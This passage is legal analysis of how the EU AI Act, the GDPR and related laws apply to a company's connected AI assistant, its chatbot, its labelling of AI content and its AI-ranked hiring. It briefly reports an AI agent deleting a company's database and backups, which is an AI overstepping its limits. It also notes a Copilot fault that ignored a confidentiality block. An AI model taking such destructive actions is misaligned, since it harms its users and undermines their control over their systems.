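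### What the Act requires of the company

The Act's risk tiers depend very little on what an assistant can open or delete. Annex III does not list searching mailboxes, moving delivery slots or running code, so a company whose assistant does these things still only has to take the literacy measures and avoid the banned practices. It does not have to keep the assistant's logs, report incidents or assign anyone to oversee it, which deployers of high-risk systems will have to do.

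The Act's definition of a serious incident, which Eduverse reproduces, applies to any AI system and includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A wiped database might well meet it. But deployers must report such incidents only when they involve high-risk systems, so a European company in PocketOS's position would have had no duty to report under the Act.

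Under the literacy duty, the people who most need training on a connected assistant may be the two or three IT staff who decide which folders and commands it gets, followed by everyone who must approve its actions. An employee who approves forty harmless actions a day will probably approve the next one without reading it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could bring more connected assistants into the high-risk category. Under the draft, a general-purpose system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promoted such uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets this as, in effect, a presumption that widely marketed assistants are high-risk. If that interpretation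 is right, a company could have Article 26 duties for an assistant that only sorts its mail, because those duties apply to the system whatever the company uses it for. The Commission seems unlikely to want this result, and the guidelines are not binding.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the draft also treats several linked systems as one for classification when each system's output influences decisions. If the logistics company's mail agent passes response times to another agent that compares dispatchers, the company cannot treat the mail agent as a harmless search tool.

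### The law that applies anyway

Other EU laws apply because of the data, sector or network involved, whatever the AI is used for. Nannini and colleagues find that most kinds of agent handle personal data, so the GDPR almost always applies alongside the AI Act. If the logistics company connects its assistant to a mailbox, the GDPR's security rules apply because the mailbox contains names, complaints and sick notes.

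Article 32 of the GDPR requires technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk. These include, where appropriate, the ability to restore data promptly after an incident and regular tests of whether the measures work. A personal data breach includes accidental loss or destruction as well as disclosure to the wrong people, whether a person or a program caused it. Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell those people. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a longer deadline and a higher threshold for notifying the authority.

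If PocketOS had been a European company, the GDPR would therefore have applied to it where the AI Act did not. PocketOS would probably have been processing data about drivers on behalf of the rental firms, so it would have had to tell those firms about the loss without undue delay, and they would have had to decide whether to notify the data protection authority. PocketOS would also have had to explain why one command could delete both the data and the backups. The Copilot fault is harder to classify. A processor may handle personal data only on its customer's instructions, and a customer could argue that a confidentiality label backed by a blocking rule is an instruction. But if the summary went only to the person who wrote the email, it is difficult to show that the fault put anyone at risk.

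Two further laws cover particular sectors. NIS2 is the EU's directive on network security, which member states put into effect through national law. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Contracts cover some of what the laws leave out.

| Source of the duty | Does it bind the logistics company? | What it adds | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
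| GDPR | Yes | Security suited to the risk; notice of breaches | Data that concern no identifiable person |
| NIS2 | Probably only if it carries parcels, since courier services are on the list and ordinary road haulage is not | Access control, backups, management responsibility; a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident | Most small firms and unlisted sectors |
| DORA | No | Control of IT risk, reports of major incidents, mandatory terms in contracts with IT suppliers | Firms outside finance |
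| Contracts and trade secret law | Yes | Confidentiality owed to clients; reasonable steps to keep secrets secret | People who are not party to the contract; losses above a supplier's liability cap |

Contracts are the least reliable of these for a customer. A company with 600 employees has less bargaining power than Microsoft or OpenAI. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience in which software providers made users responsible for managing risks that the users often could not control in practice. The company's own clients will still hold it to its promise of confidentiality, whether or not it can recover anything from its supplier.

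None of these laws lists the settings an office assistant should have, so the company has to work out what "appropriate" means. Nannini and colleagues report that a draft European cybersecurity standard gives the example of an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. They also argue for enforcing such limits outside the language model. For example, the mail server should refuse a deletion, because the model may not follow a written instruction not to delete anything. For the logistics company, this would mean read-only access by default, a person's approval before messages go to customers, and backups that the assistant's account cannot reach. Because a supplier's controls can also fail, as the Copilot fault shows, the IT department could plant a labelled test email every month and ask the assistant about it. This takes a few minutes and would be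 better evidence of security than a policy document.

These measures protect data much better than they protect people from harmful actions by the assistant. If the assistant sends those 300 customers the wrong delivery time, no data have been leaked or lost, so the GDPR's security rules are of little help. The customers have whatever rights their contracts give them.

### Whether the list of uses misses agents

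Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The European Commission replied in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category but the existing definitions are sufficient to cover them. Nannini and colleagues agree, because the definition expressly includes systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence their surroundings. The Commission added that its views on agents were "only preliminary".

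The second objection is that covering agents achieves little because most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions: that one can draw a clear boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible have clearly separate roles. All three are less reliable for an agent that gets a new connection every month. Gardhouse and colleagues focus mainly on high-risk agents, and they find that even for these, the rules on performance and oversight are poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

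Annex III classifies AI systems by area of use. An assistant that can only read job applications and suggest a shortlist is high-risk because it affects people's access to work, but one that can delete a logistics company's entire planning system is not, unless it is used in another listed area such as critical infrastructure. This classification makes sense as a ranking of threats to fundamental rights, but it is almost useless for judging how much damage a connected assistant could do quickly.

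Defenders of the Act can reply that it was never meant to serve the second purpose. A company bears much of the loss when its agent wipes its files, so it already has a reason to be careful, and the GDPR protects the people whose data are in those files. This argument is persuasive for exposed data but less so for actions that harm clients and customers, as the rental firms found. It also assumes that companies understand what they have connected.

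The Commission relies more on the duties of providers. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October 2026 that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission pointed to the rule that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life. These duties also help employers, because a model less prone to destructive mistakes is safer to use at work.

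But they have little bearing on the logistics company. The code of practice for these providers requires them to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An agent that reschedules the wrong lorries will rarely pose any of these. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools and permissions. In an office, the deployer often does this. The incidents regulators are now dealing with also happened elsewhere. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, and the legal experts Soares interviewed disagreed about how far the Act applies to models that are still in testing.

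A modest rule could close much of the gap without applying the full high-risk regime. It could require any organisation that lets an assistant change or delete records to log the assistant's actions and tell affected clients when something goes wrong. Careful IT departments already do most of this, but the rule would mean more paperwork for firms whose assistant only files invoices.

A duty for agents with wide permissions would need new legislation, because the Commission could not introduce it by itself. The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add new uses to it, and it must consider autonomy among other factors. But Article 7 only allows new uses within areas already on the list, such as employment or education, and general office work is not one of them.

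## Publishing content and answering customers: the transparency duties

The logistics company's marketing department uses the assistant to write posts and make pictures, and in the autumn the company adds a chatbot to its website for customers tracking their deliveries. People who read the posts, see the pictures or use the chatbot may not realise that a machine is involved. Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is meant to protect them.

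The fullest guide to the transparency duties is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker nevertheless expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

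### Who owes what

Providers must build their systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI, and must mark the output in a way that software can detect. Deployers must label some of the content they make and tell people when they are subject to emotion recognition, which the Act mostly bans at work.

| What the company does | What Article 50 requires | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a finished chatbot for its website | Visitors learn that they are dealing with AI | The chatbot's provider |
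| Has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name | The same notice, plus machine-readable marks in the output | The company, as provider |
| Writes text or makes pictures with the office assistant | Machine-readable marks in the output | The assistant's provider |
| Makes a realistic picture, recording or video of a person, place or event that could pass as genuine | A label people can see or hear | The company, as deployer |
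| Publishes AI text on a matter of public interest that nobody has properly reviewed | A label people can see or hear | The company, as deployer |

Machine-readable marks include signed data attached to an image file and watermarks hidden in its pixels. They don't replace the deployer's label, because a person looking at the image can't see them. They are weakest for text, the output offices produce most. Plain text can't carry attached data, so the only way to mark it is with a watermark in the choice of words. The code of practice that accompanies Article 50 doesn't require this watermark for text under 200 tokens, which the law firm Paul Weiss (2026) puts at about 150 words. Most chatbot replies and many company posts will therefore carry no mark.

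### A chatbot under the company's own name

Visitors must be told no later than their first exchange with the chatbot that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission limits that exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. The exception covers an internal assistant for trained staff but not a helpdesk chatbot on a website. A plain sentence at the start of the conversation is normally enough, although the Commission thinks that riskier uses, such as handling complaints, will probably need reminders along the way. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant".

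The letters that customer service drafts with the assistant need no such notice. A clerk reviews and sends them, so the customer is corresponding with the clerk. But the provider of the agent that changes delivery slots and messages customers by itself must design it to disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting.

All of these duties fall on the provider, so the company needs to know whether it has become one. It is a provider only if it meets both parts of the definition, the one about developing the system and the one about the name. In the Commission's examples, a business that builds a chatbot in-house for its own use is a provider. So is one that modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and then runs it under its own name. If a customer uses a finished product without modifying it, the vendor remains the provider.

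Most companies will be somewhere between these examples. Suppose the logistics company rents a finished chatbot, calls it Frieda and uploads its delivery terms. It has put its own name on the system, which meets one half of the definition of a provider, but filling in a product in the way its maker intended is hardly development. If its IT department instead connects a language model to the website and writes the instructions itself, the company has developed a system, even if the work took only an afternoon. If an agency does the same work for it, the company has had a system developed and is again the provider. As the provider, it would owe the notice, the marks and a way for outsiders to check them. It could use the model maker's watermark but would remain responsible for whether the watermark met the rules. A contract clause stating who the provider is is worth including, though it cannot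 override the definition. High-risk uses can change a company's role in other ways.

It is hard to say which rules cover a company that rents a chatbot with a working AI notice, then hides the notice and presents the chatbot as a human employee with a name and photograph. The vendor supplied a compliant product, and Article 50 does not require the deployer to tell visitors that they are dealing with an AI system. An authority might treat the change as a modification that makes the company a provider. Otherwise, the case falls under consumer law, which prohibits misleading customers about the main characteristics of a service.

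### Synthetic people and places

The duty to label deep fakes applies to content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anyone or anything that could plausibly exist. On that reading, the synthetic driver in the company's video is a deep fake although he resembles nobody in particular. This stretches the wording, and a court might not follow it. The Commission reasons that a realistic stranger can deceive people as well as a copy of a celebrity can. That is true of a fake witness or a fake customer, but less obviously true of a driver shown standing beside a lorry.

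Intent doesn't matter, and the company has to consider the people in its likely audience who are easiest to mislead, such as children. A picture that nobody would take as genuine needs no label. One of the Commission's examples is an advert in which mice argue about cheese. Routine corrections of colour or noise need no label either. The same is true of a real product shown against an AI-made background, as long as the advert does not mislead people about the product. If the AI makes the product look better than it is, the picture counts as a deep fake.

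### How much text is left to label

Text needs a label only if the company publishes it, its purpose is to inform the public, and it concerns a matter of public interest. The European Commission defines public interest broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety, the environment and any economic development people might reasonably debate, so the other two conditions exclude more text. Letters to customers and pages on the company's internal network are not published. The Commission also excludes a consultant's advice to a client, which suggests that the dispatchers' reports are outside the duty too. The duty also doesn't cover a chatbot's summary that only the person who asked can see. Advertising copy, such as a slogan about fast delivery, and product descriptions need no label unless they make claims about matters like health, safety or sustainability. An AI-written claim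 that the fleet is climate-neutral may therefore need one.

Most of what remains falls under the exception for reviewed text, which has two conditions. First, somebody with relevant knowledge must have examined the substance of the text, or a responsible editor must have exercised real control over it. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must at least include checking the facts. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system review the text does not count. The company should also make it easy to find out who is responsible, for instance in the legal notice on its website.

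The text an ordinary employer still has to label is mainly text that goes online without anyone reading it. The logistics company might run a feed that turns traffic reports into public notices about road closures and strikes. This resembles one of the Commission's examples, a weather institute's AI-written storm warning. If an EU ministry had published the Australian consultancy report with the invented references, the report would probably not have qualified for the exception either, because nobody can have checked the facts in a report that cites nonexistent works.

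The text duty is therefore mostly an incentive to review, because a company must label the text only if it publishes it without review. The rule is sensible, since a competent reader can catch an invented figure that a label would leave in place. However, nobody outside the company can tell a careful review from a quick click on "approve". According to Paul Weiss, the code of practice requires documented workflows, not just an assertion that the review took place. But a record of who approved a text and when is easy to produce, and it would look the same even if that person had never opened the source.

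### A memo, a press release, an advert and a blog post

If the managing director uses the assistant to write a memo to staff about new holiday rules, the memo needs no label, because the labelling duty covers text only when it is published. A video of a synthetic version of her reading out the same message needs a label even if only staff see it. The European Commission's examples of deep fakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees.

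The company then announces that it will close a depot that employs eighty people. The press release concerns a matter of public interest because local people will want to debate the closure. The press officer drafts it with the assistant and checks the figures with the personnel department. Because the press officer then approves the text and the company takes responsibility for it, it needs no label. An hour before publication, somebody asks the assistant to make the second half livelier. Under the guidelines, a substantive AI change after approval ends this exception, so someone has to review the text again or the company has to label it.

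The Polish version of the release may also need a label. The Commission treats AI translation as routine editing for the purpose of the provider's marks, but its example of a published translation that doesn't need the deployer's label is one that a person has reviewed. If nobody at the company reads Polish, the safe course is to label that version or pay someone to check it.

The advert with the synthetic driver needs a label from its first frame, and again later if people are likely to start watching halfway through. The Act allows a more discreet label for evidently artistic or creative works, but the Commission will not extend this to most advertising. For example, an advert in which a synthetic influencer demonstrates a real product needs the full label. A video made before 2 August 2026 needs no label, even if it is still running. The company also has no duty under this rule if it leaves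 the agency it commissions to decide whether and how to use AI, because the agency is then the deployer. This gives a company that wants to avoid the label a reason not to ask whether the agency uses AI.

It is unclear what this label protects viewers from. An actor can play a driver in an advert without any notice under the Act, and most viewers know that adverts use actors. The case for a label is much stronger when the synthetic person praises the company as a satisfied customer, although consumer law already covers invented endorsements.

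Finally, the company publishes an AI-drafted blog post against the town's plan to ban lorries at night. The head of operations, who knows the subject, checks the traffic figures and corrects two of them, so the text needs no label. The post includes a photorealistic AI image of lorries jammed in the town's main street at noon. The image needs a label because it shows a real place and an event that never happened, and the exception for human review covers only text. Readers might reasonably take the label on the image to mean that a person wrote the article.

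### What signing the code proves

Companies can use the code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in June 2026, to meet these duties. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out four commitments for deployers: to label deep fakes and published text, to maintain internal processes, to label artistic works in a suitable way, and to apply human review and editorial control to published text. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that labels must be noticeable under normal conditions and, where possible, part of the content itself, while internal processes should be in proportion to a company's size.

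The Commission has also issued three icons, which Paul Weiss describes. One marks content made entirely by AI, another marks content that AI has altered, and the third is a plain version with further details that readers can open. Any deployer may use them, whether or not it has signed the code, as Garina notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026). For audio, deployers can use a spoken notice.

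By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had counted 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, which make the best-known office assistants, signed only as providers. Lufthansa signed both parts. The deployer list consists largely of small consultancies, media companies and advertising agencies, and fourteen entries are national offices of two agencies, McCann and Universal Media. The list includes few employers whose main business is outside communication or technology, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary companies label their content.

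The same Commission page overstates the code's effect when it describes it as a way to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance". Bontcheva and colleagues write in the code itself that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Faegre Drinker tells its clients that signing is no safe harbour. According to the European Commission's guidelines, authorities will focus their inspections of signatories on whether they have carried out the code's measures, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that have not signed should expect to explain their own measures, ideally by comparing them with the code, and may receive more requests for information.

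Signing makes little difference for the logistics company, which publishes a few videos a year and a blog. Its legal duty is the same either way, and it can use the icons without signing. If it signed, it would also need documented procedures and staff awareness measures, which may be more work than the labelling itself. An advertising agency that creates synthetic people every day has more to gain from signing.

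### Intimate images

Some content remains unlawful even when the company labels it clearly. The 2026 amendment bans realistic intimate depictions of people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material, in pictures, video and audio. According to the preamble, providers are in breach if they market a system intended for such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system and they have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

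The ban is narrower for deployers because it applies only if their purpose is to make such material. If it is, the ban applies whether the system was built for that, lacked proper filters, or had filters that the user got around. If marketing asks for a picture of staff at the summer party and the tool returns something indecent, the company has not broken the ban, though it could break other laws by keeping or sharing the picture. The ban does not cover cartoonish images or images to which the person has explicitly consented.

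The more likely workplace case is an employee who uses the company's image tool to make a fake nude image of a colleague from a photograph. Ordinarily, only the employee has the forbidden purpose, not the company. But the Act exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal, so he might argue that the ban does not bind him either. It is doubtful that harassing a colleague with an employer's software counts as "purely personal". Criminal law is the better tool against him, and the employer's duty to protect the colleague comes from labour law.

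### Whether labels improve judgement

Labelling content as AI-generated can make readers trust it less, although the code's drafters say that a label informs people about the origin of content and not about whether they can trust it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*, tested labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

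The label therefore made readers more sceptical without helping them tell true headlines from false ones. In the second experiment, this happened because people assumed that no human had been involved in producing the text. This gives some support to the exception for reviewed text, since a label on a carefully checked article would mislead readers about how it was made. It also supports separate icons for generated and modified content, provided people notice the difference.

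Labelling argumentative text as AI-generated may barely reduce its persuasiveness. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive or accurate participants found the message. The blog post against the lorry ban would probably persuade the town just as well with a label.

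Labels on video have a similar limit. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the video's influence but did not eliminate it, and some participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession. Similarly, viewers who know that the satisfied customer in a video is synthetic may still think that real customers are satisfied.

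Disclosing AI use can also make people trust honest companies and employees less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, designers, investment funds and others who did or did not disclose that they had used AI. Those who disclosed it were trusted less every time. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when the professor disclosed using AI for grading, and investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when it disclosed using AI in its advertising. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell less among people who liked technology, but it still fell.

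Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when people admitted it themselves. If the hidden marks that Article 50 requires from providers work, a journalist can test the company's advert and find that the driver is synthetic, which gives the company a reason to add the label that the same article requires from deployers. Short text often has no detectable mark, so a company that doesn't disclose AI use there is unlikely to be exposed. Most employees don't face this choice, because the Act never requires a clerk to tell a customer or a colleague that AI helped with a letter.

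The commercial cost of disclosure is clearest with chatbots. Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls from either chatbots or human staff. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient salespeople. When they disclosed at the start that they were machines, purchases fell by nearly 80%. The figure is unlikely to carry over to customer service today, because customers have grown used to chatbots since 2019 and asking about a late parcel is not like buying a loan. But the study shows that customers act on the notice, and why a company might want to hide it. Some customers who hung up may have missed a good offer, but it was up to them whether to deal with a machine.

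Labelling only some content may also make the rest look more reliable than it is. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear, Collins and colleagues (2020) put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines. People then judged the false headlines without a warning to be more accurate than a group that saw no warnings did. Those warnings were about truth, not AI, so the result applies here only by analogy. Still, Article 50 leaves much content unlabelled, and readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled post came from a person, an AI with a careful reviewer, an AI writing on a topic outside the rule, or a company that broke the law.

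None of these experiments used the EU icons, and most ran online with people who had little at stake. On this evidence, labels tell people where content comes from, which is what the law requires, but help them much less in judging whether the content is right.

### When the chatbot is wrong

The dispute best known to companies with chatbots concerned a wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. The airline refused because its policy, set out on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

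In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

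Article 50 would not have helped Moffatt, because a notice at the top of the conversation would have satisfied the Act without correcting the answer about the fare. Moffatt won under an ordinary rule about careless statements that lead customers to lose money, which applies whether or not the chatbot counts as AI and whoever built it. A Canadian small-claims decision does not bind European courts. In the EU, national contract and consumer law would decide such a case, and the outcome could depend on how definite the chatbot's answer was and on any warning beside it. But a European company would be unwise to expect more success with Air Canada's argument.

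The risk of having to pay for wrong answers gives the logistics company a better reason to test its chatbot than anything in Article 50. Someone in customer service could ask it fifty real questions about compensation, deadlines and damaged goods, and compare the replies with the company's terms. They could then have the chatbot refer any question it tends to get wrong to a person.

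## Ranking job applicants: high-risk use and the change of legal role

The logistics company advertises for a dispatcher and gets 200 applications. Its recruiter pastes all the CVs and the job description into the office assistant and asks for the best ten. She reads those ten CVs, invites six people to an interview and rejects everyone else.

Until 2 December 2027, the AI Act imposes hardly more duties on the company for ranking applicants with an AI assistant than for writing a letter with one. Other laws still protect the applicants. The GDPR, for example, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people, and it is hard to identify a human decision behind the rejection of 190 applicants whose CVs nobody opened.

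After that date, the recruiter's request is one of the clearest high-risk uses of AI in office work. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as its example of high-risk AI in employment. It is much less clear whether the duties fall on the company or on the maker that sold it the assistant.

### Why the ranking is high-risk

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An assistant that reads CVs and recommends ten applicants easily meets this definition, but a spreadsheet filter that keeps all applicants with a lorry licence probably does not, because it applies a rule that a person wrote.

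Point 4(a) of Annex III lists systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission interprets "evaluate" broadly. A system evaluates candidates if its output appreciably influences the decision, for instance by putting some applicants ahead of others. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and returns the "top 5 candidates". The tool is high-risk even though the recruiters are free to overrule it. Human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list, even if the recruiter read the ten CVs herself, because it does not change what the system is for.

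The entry also protects self-employed people. If the company used the assistant to choose among freelance drivers, that would be high-risk too. Comparing offers in a tender is not high-risk unless the company is in effect choosing between individuals.

Under Article 6(3), the provider of a listed system may treat it as not high-risk if it is intended only to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare an assessment that someone else will make. The Commission wants authorities to interpret these exceptions narrowly because they deprive people of rules that protect their fundamental rights.

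The recruiter's request fits none of these exceptions. Ranking is a value judgement, so it is not merely procedural. Nobody had finished assessing the applicants, so there was no result to improve, and there were no past decisions to check. Preparation covers tasks such as indexing, searching and linking files, but a specific recommendation about the applicants is already part of assessing them. The answer might be different if the recruiter had read all 200 CVs, written her own shortlist and then asked the assistant to find contradictions in her notes.

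Even then, she might not qualify for an exception, because none applies when a listed system profiles people. Profiling, a term from the GDPR, means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants by how well they would do a job is clearly profiling. The draft gives the example of a system that checks whether recruitment decisions are consistent with earlier ones. Such a system could normally qualify for an exception, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters who made the decisions.

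Splitting the work into two prompts, one to extract each applicant's experience and another to score it, would not help the recruiter either, because the draft's rule on linked systems would treat both steps as one.

### Neighbouring uses

Personnel departments use assistants for many tasks that look similar. Most of the clerical tasks fall outside the high-risk category, according to the examples in the draft, which the European Commission also publishes on its AI Act service desk.

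| Use | Result under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write an advert from tasks and qualifications the recruiter has listed | Exempt | Little influence on who succeeds |
| Write the advert and choose the qualifications as well | High-risk | The requirements affect who has a chance |
| Check an advert for discriminatory wording | Not on the list | It selects nobody |
| Arrange interview times | Exempt | Purely logistical |
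| Organise CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | No material effect on selection |
| Confirm a professional licence in an official register | Exempt | A factual yes or no |
| Search job sites for people who match set criteria | High-risk | It determines whom the recruiter sees |
| Assign work by availability, permits or distance | Not on the list | Neutral requirements of the job |
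| Assign work by punctuality, ratings or refused shifts | High-risk | It judges behaviour |

A recruiter who types "write an advert for a dispatcher" will get a text with requirements that nobody at the company decided on, perhaps five years' experience and a degree. Letting the assistant choose the requirements is already a high-risk use. The European Commission warns that requirements based on past recruitment can put disadvantaged groups at a further disadvantage. To avoid this, the recruiter can write the list of requirements herself and let the assistant turn it into prose. A system that picks which users of a social network see the advert, according to their age or career, is also high-risk, but placing the advert on a logistics website is not.

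Using an assistant to arrange interviews is harmless as long as it only matches calendars, sends reminders and books a sign language interpreter for an applicant who asks for one. The task would no longer be purely logistical if the assistant offered the first slots to the applicants it rated strongest.

One of the Commission's examples of task allocation would fit the logistics company. A retail or logistics firm uses a scheduler that ranks workers for each slot by punctuality, missed shifts, refused shifts and managers' ratings, and gives the most important shifts to the best performers. Lower-ranked workers get less important shifts, possibly fewer of them, and lower variable pay. This is high-risk, whereas sending the nearest driver, or one with a forklift permit, is not. A team leader who asks the assistant who should take the Rotterdam run, and pastes in last month's complaints to inform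 its answer, is using it for the high-risk kind of allocation.

Summarising a single CV is the hardest of these cases, and the draft has no example of it. Software that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the high-risk list because it assesses nobody, while a "competence profile" that influences who gets on the shortlist falls inside. A recruiter who asks for a list of employers and dates gets facts, but if she asks whether the applicant would suit the job, she gets an evaluation, even if she asks about only one person at a time. The ordinary request, "summarise this CV", falls between the two because it leaves the assistant to choose what matters. It can do little harm when the recruiter makes it once, for someone she is about to meet anyway. If she makes it for 200 applicants and then reads only the summaries, the assistant starts to work like a filter. A cautious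 company should fix the headings in advance and forbid adjectives.

All these examples describe products built for one job. The provider is the one who claims an exception, and it must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. The logistics company uses one assistant to write adverts, book interviews and rank people, so no maker could describe it as intended only for a narrow procedural task.

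### How a customer becomes a provider

The Act classifies systems, not individual requests, as high-risk, based on the intended purpose set by the provider. If the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation leave out recruitment, the assistant is not high-risk when it is sold.

Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the duties of its provider. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The rule makes sense for a software company that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment product. Applied to a personnel department, however, it makes an employer that only bought licences the legal provider of a hiring system.

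As the system's manufacturer, the company would have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, show that the training and testing data meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, keep logs, ensure accuracy and security, and run a quality management system. It would then have to assess whether the system conforms with the Act, sign a declaration, register the system, monitor how it performs and report serious incidents. The company would do the conformity assessment itself, because the Act does not require an outside body to check hiring systems.

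That is cheaper than an external audit, but it does not supply the missing facts. The company has never seen the data on which the maker trained the model, cannot explain why the model preferred one applicant to another, and cannot stop the maker from replacing the model. With 600 employees, it may count as a small mid-cap, a category for firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The 2026 amendment lets such firms use a simplified form for the technical documentation, but the form still requires information that only the maker has. Technical standards will not help much for now either. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update, and it covers quality management.

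It is unsettled whether typing a request is enough to "modify the intended purpose". On a literal reading it is not, because the Act defines the intended purpose through the provider's statements, which a recruiter cannot change. The Act also has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses outside the intended purpose, and the European Commission insists on keeping the two apart. On this reading, the recruiter misused the assistant but did not make it a high-risk system, and nobody owes the 190 rejected applicants anything under the high-risk rules. It seems unlikely that the legislators intended this result.

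A more sensible test would be whether the company has adopted the use. If the personnel department has a saved prompt for ranking, a written procedure that includes it, or its own customised version of the assistant, the company has given the system a new purpose. If one recruiter ranks people in breach of a company rule, that looks more like misuse. Under this test, a company benefits from having a ban even if it does not enforce it, so an authority should ask what the company knew and what it did when it found out.

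The Commission has announced separate guidelines on Article 25, which are meant to explain when each route to becoming a provider applies. They do not seem to have appeared as of early December 2026, and they matter more to ordinary employers than almost anything else still pending under the Act.

### When the assistant is high-risk from the start

The draft guidelines on classification would relieve employers of much of this burden. If paragraph 12 remains in the final version, an assistant sold for every purpose will be high-risk from the start unless its maker has consistently excluded high-risk uses. Article 25(1)(c) would not apply to such an assistant, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The maker would have the provider's duties, and the logistics company would have the much lighter duties of a deployer.

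There is a good practical argument for this. The maker knows how it trained the model, can test it on thousands of CVs and earns money from every licence, while a haulier cannot do that testing. The paragraph would also stop makers from promoting a use on their websites while forbidding it in their terms. DLA Piper notes that many makers explicitly advertise their assistants for personnel work and recruitment.

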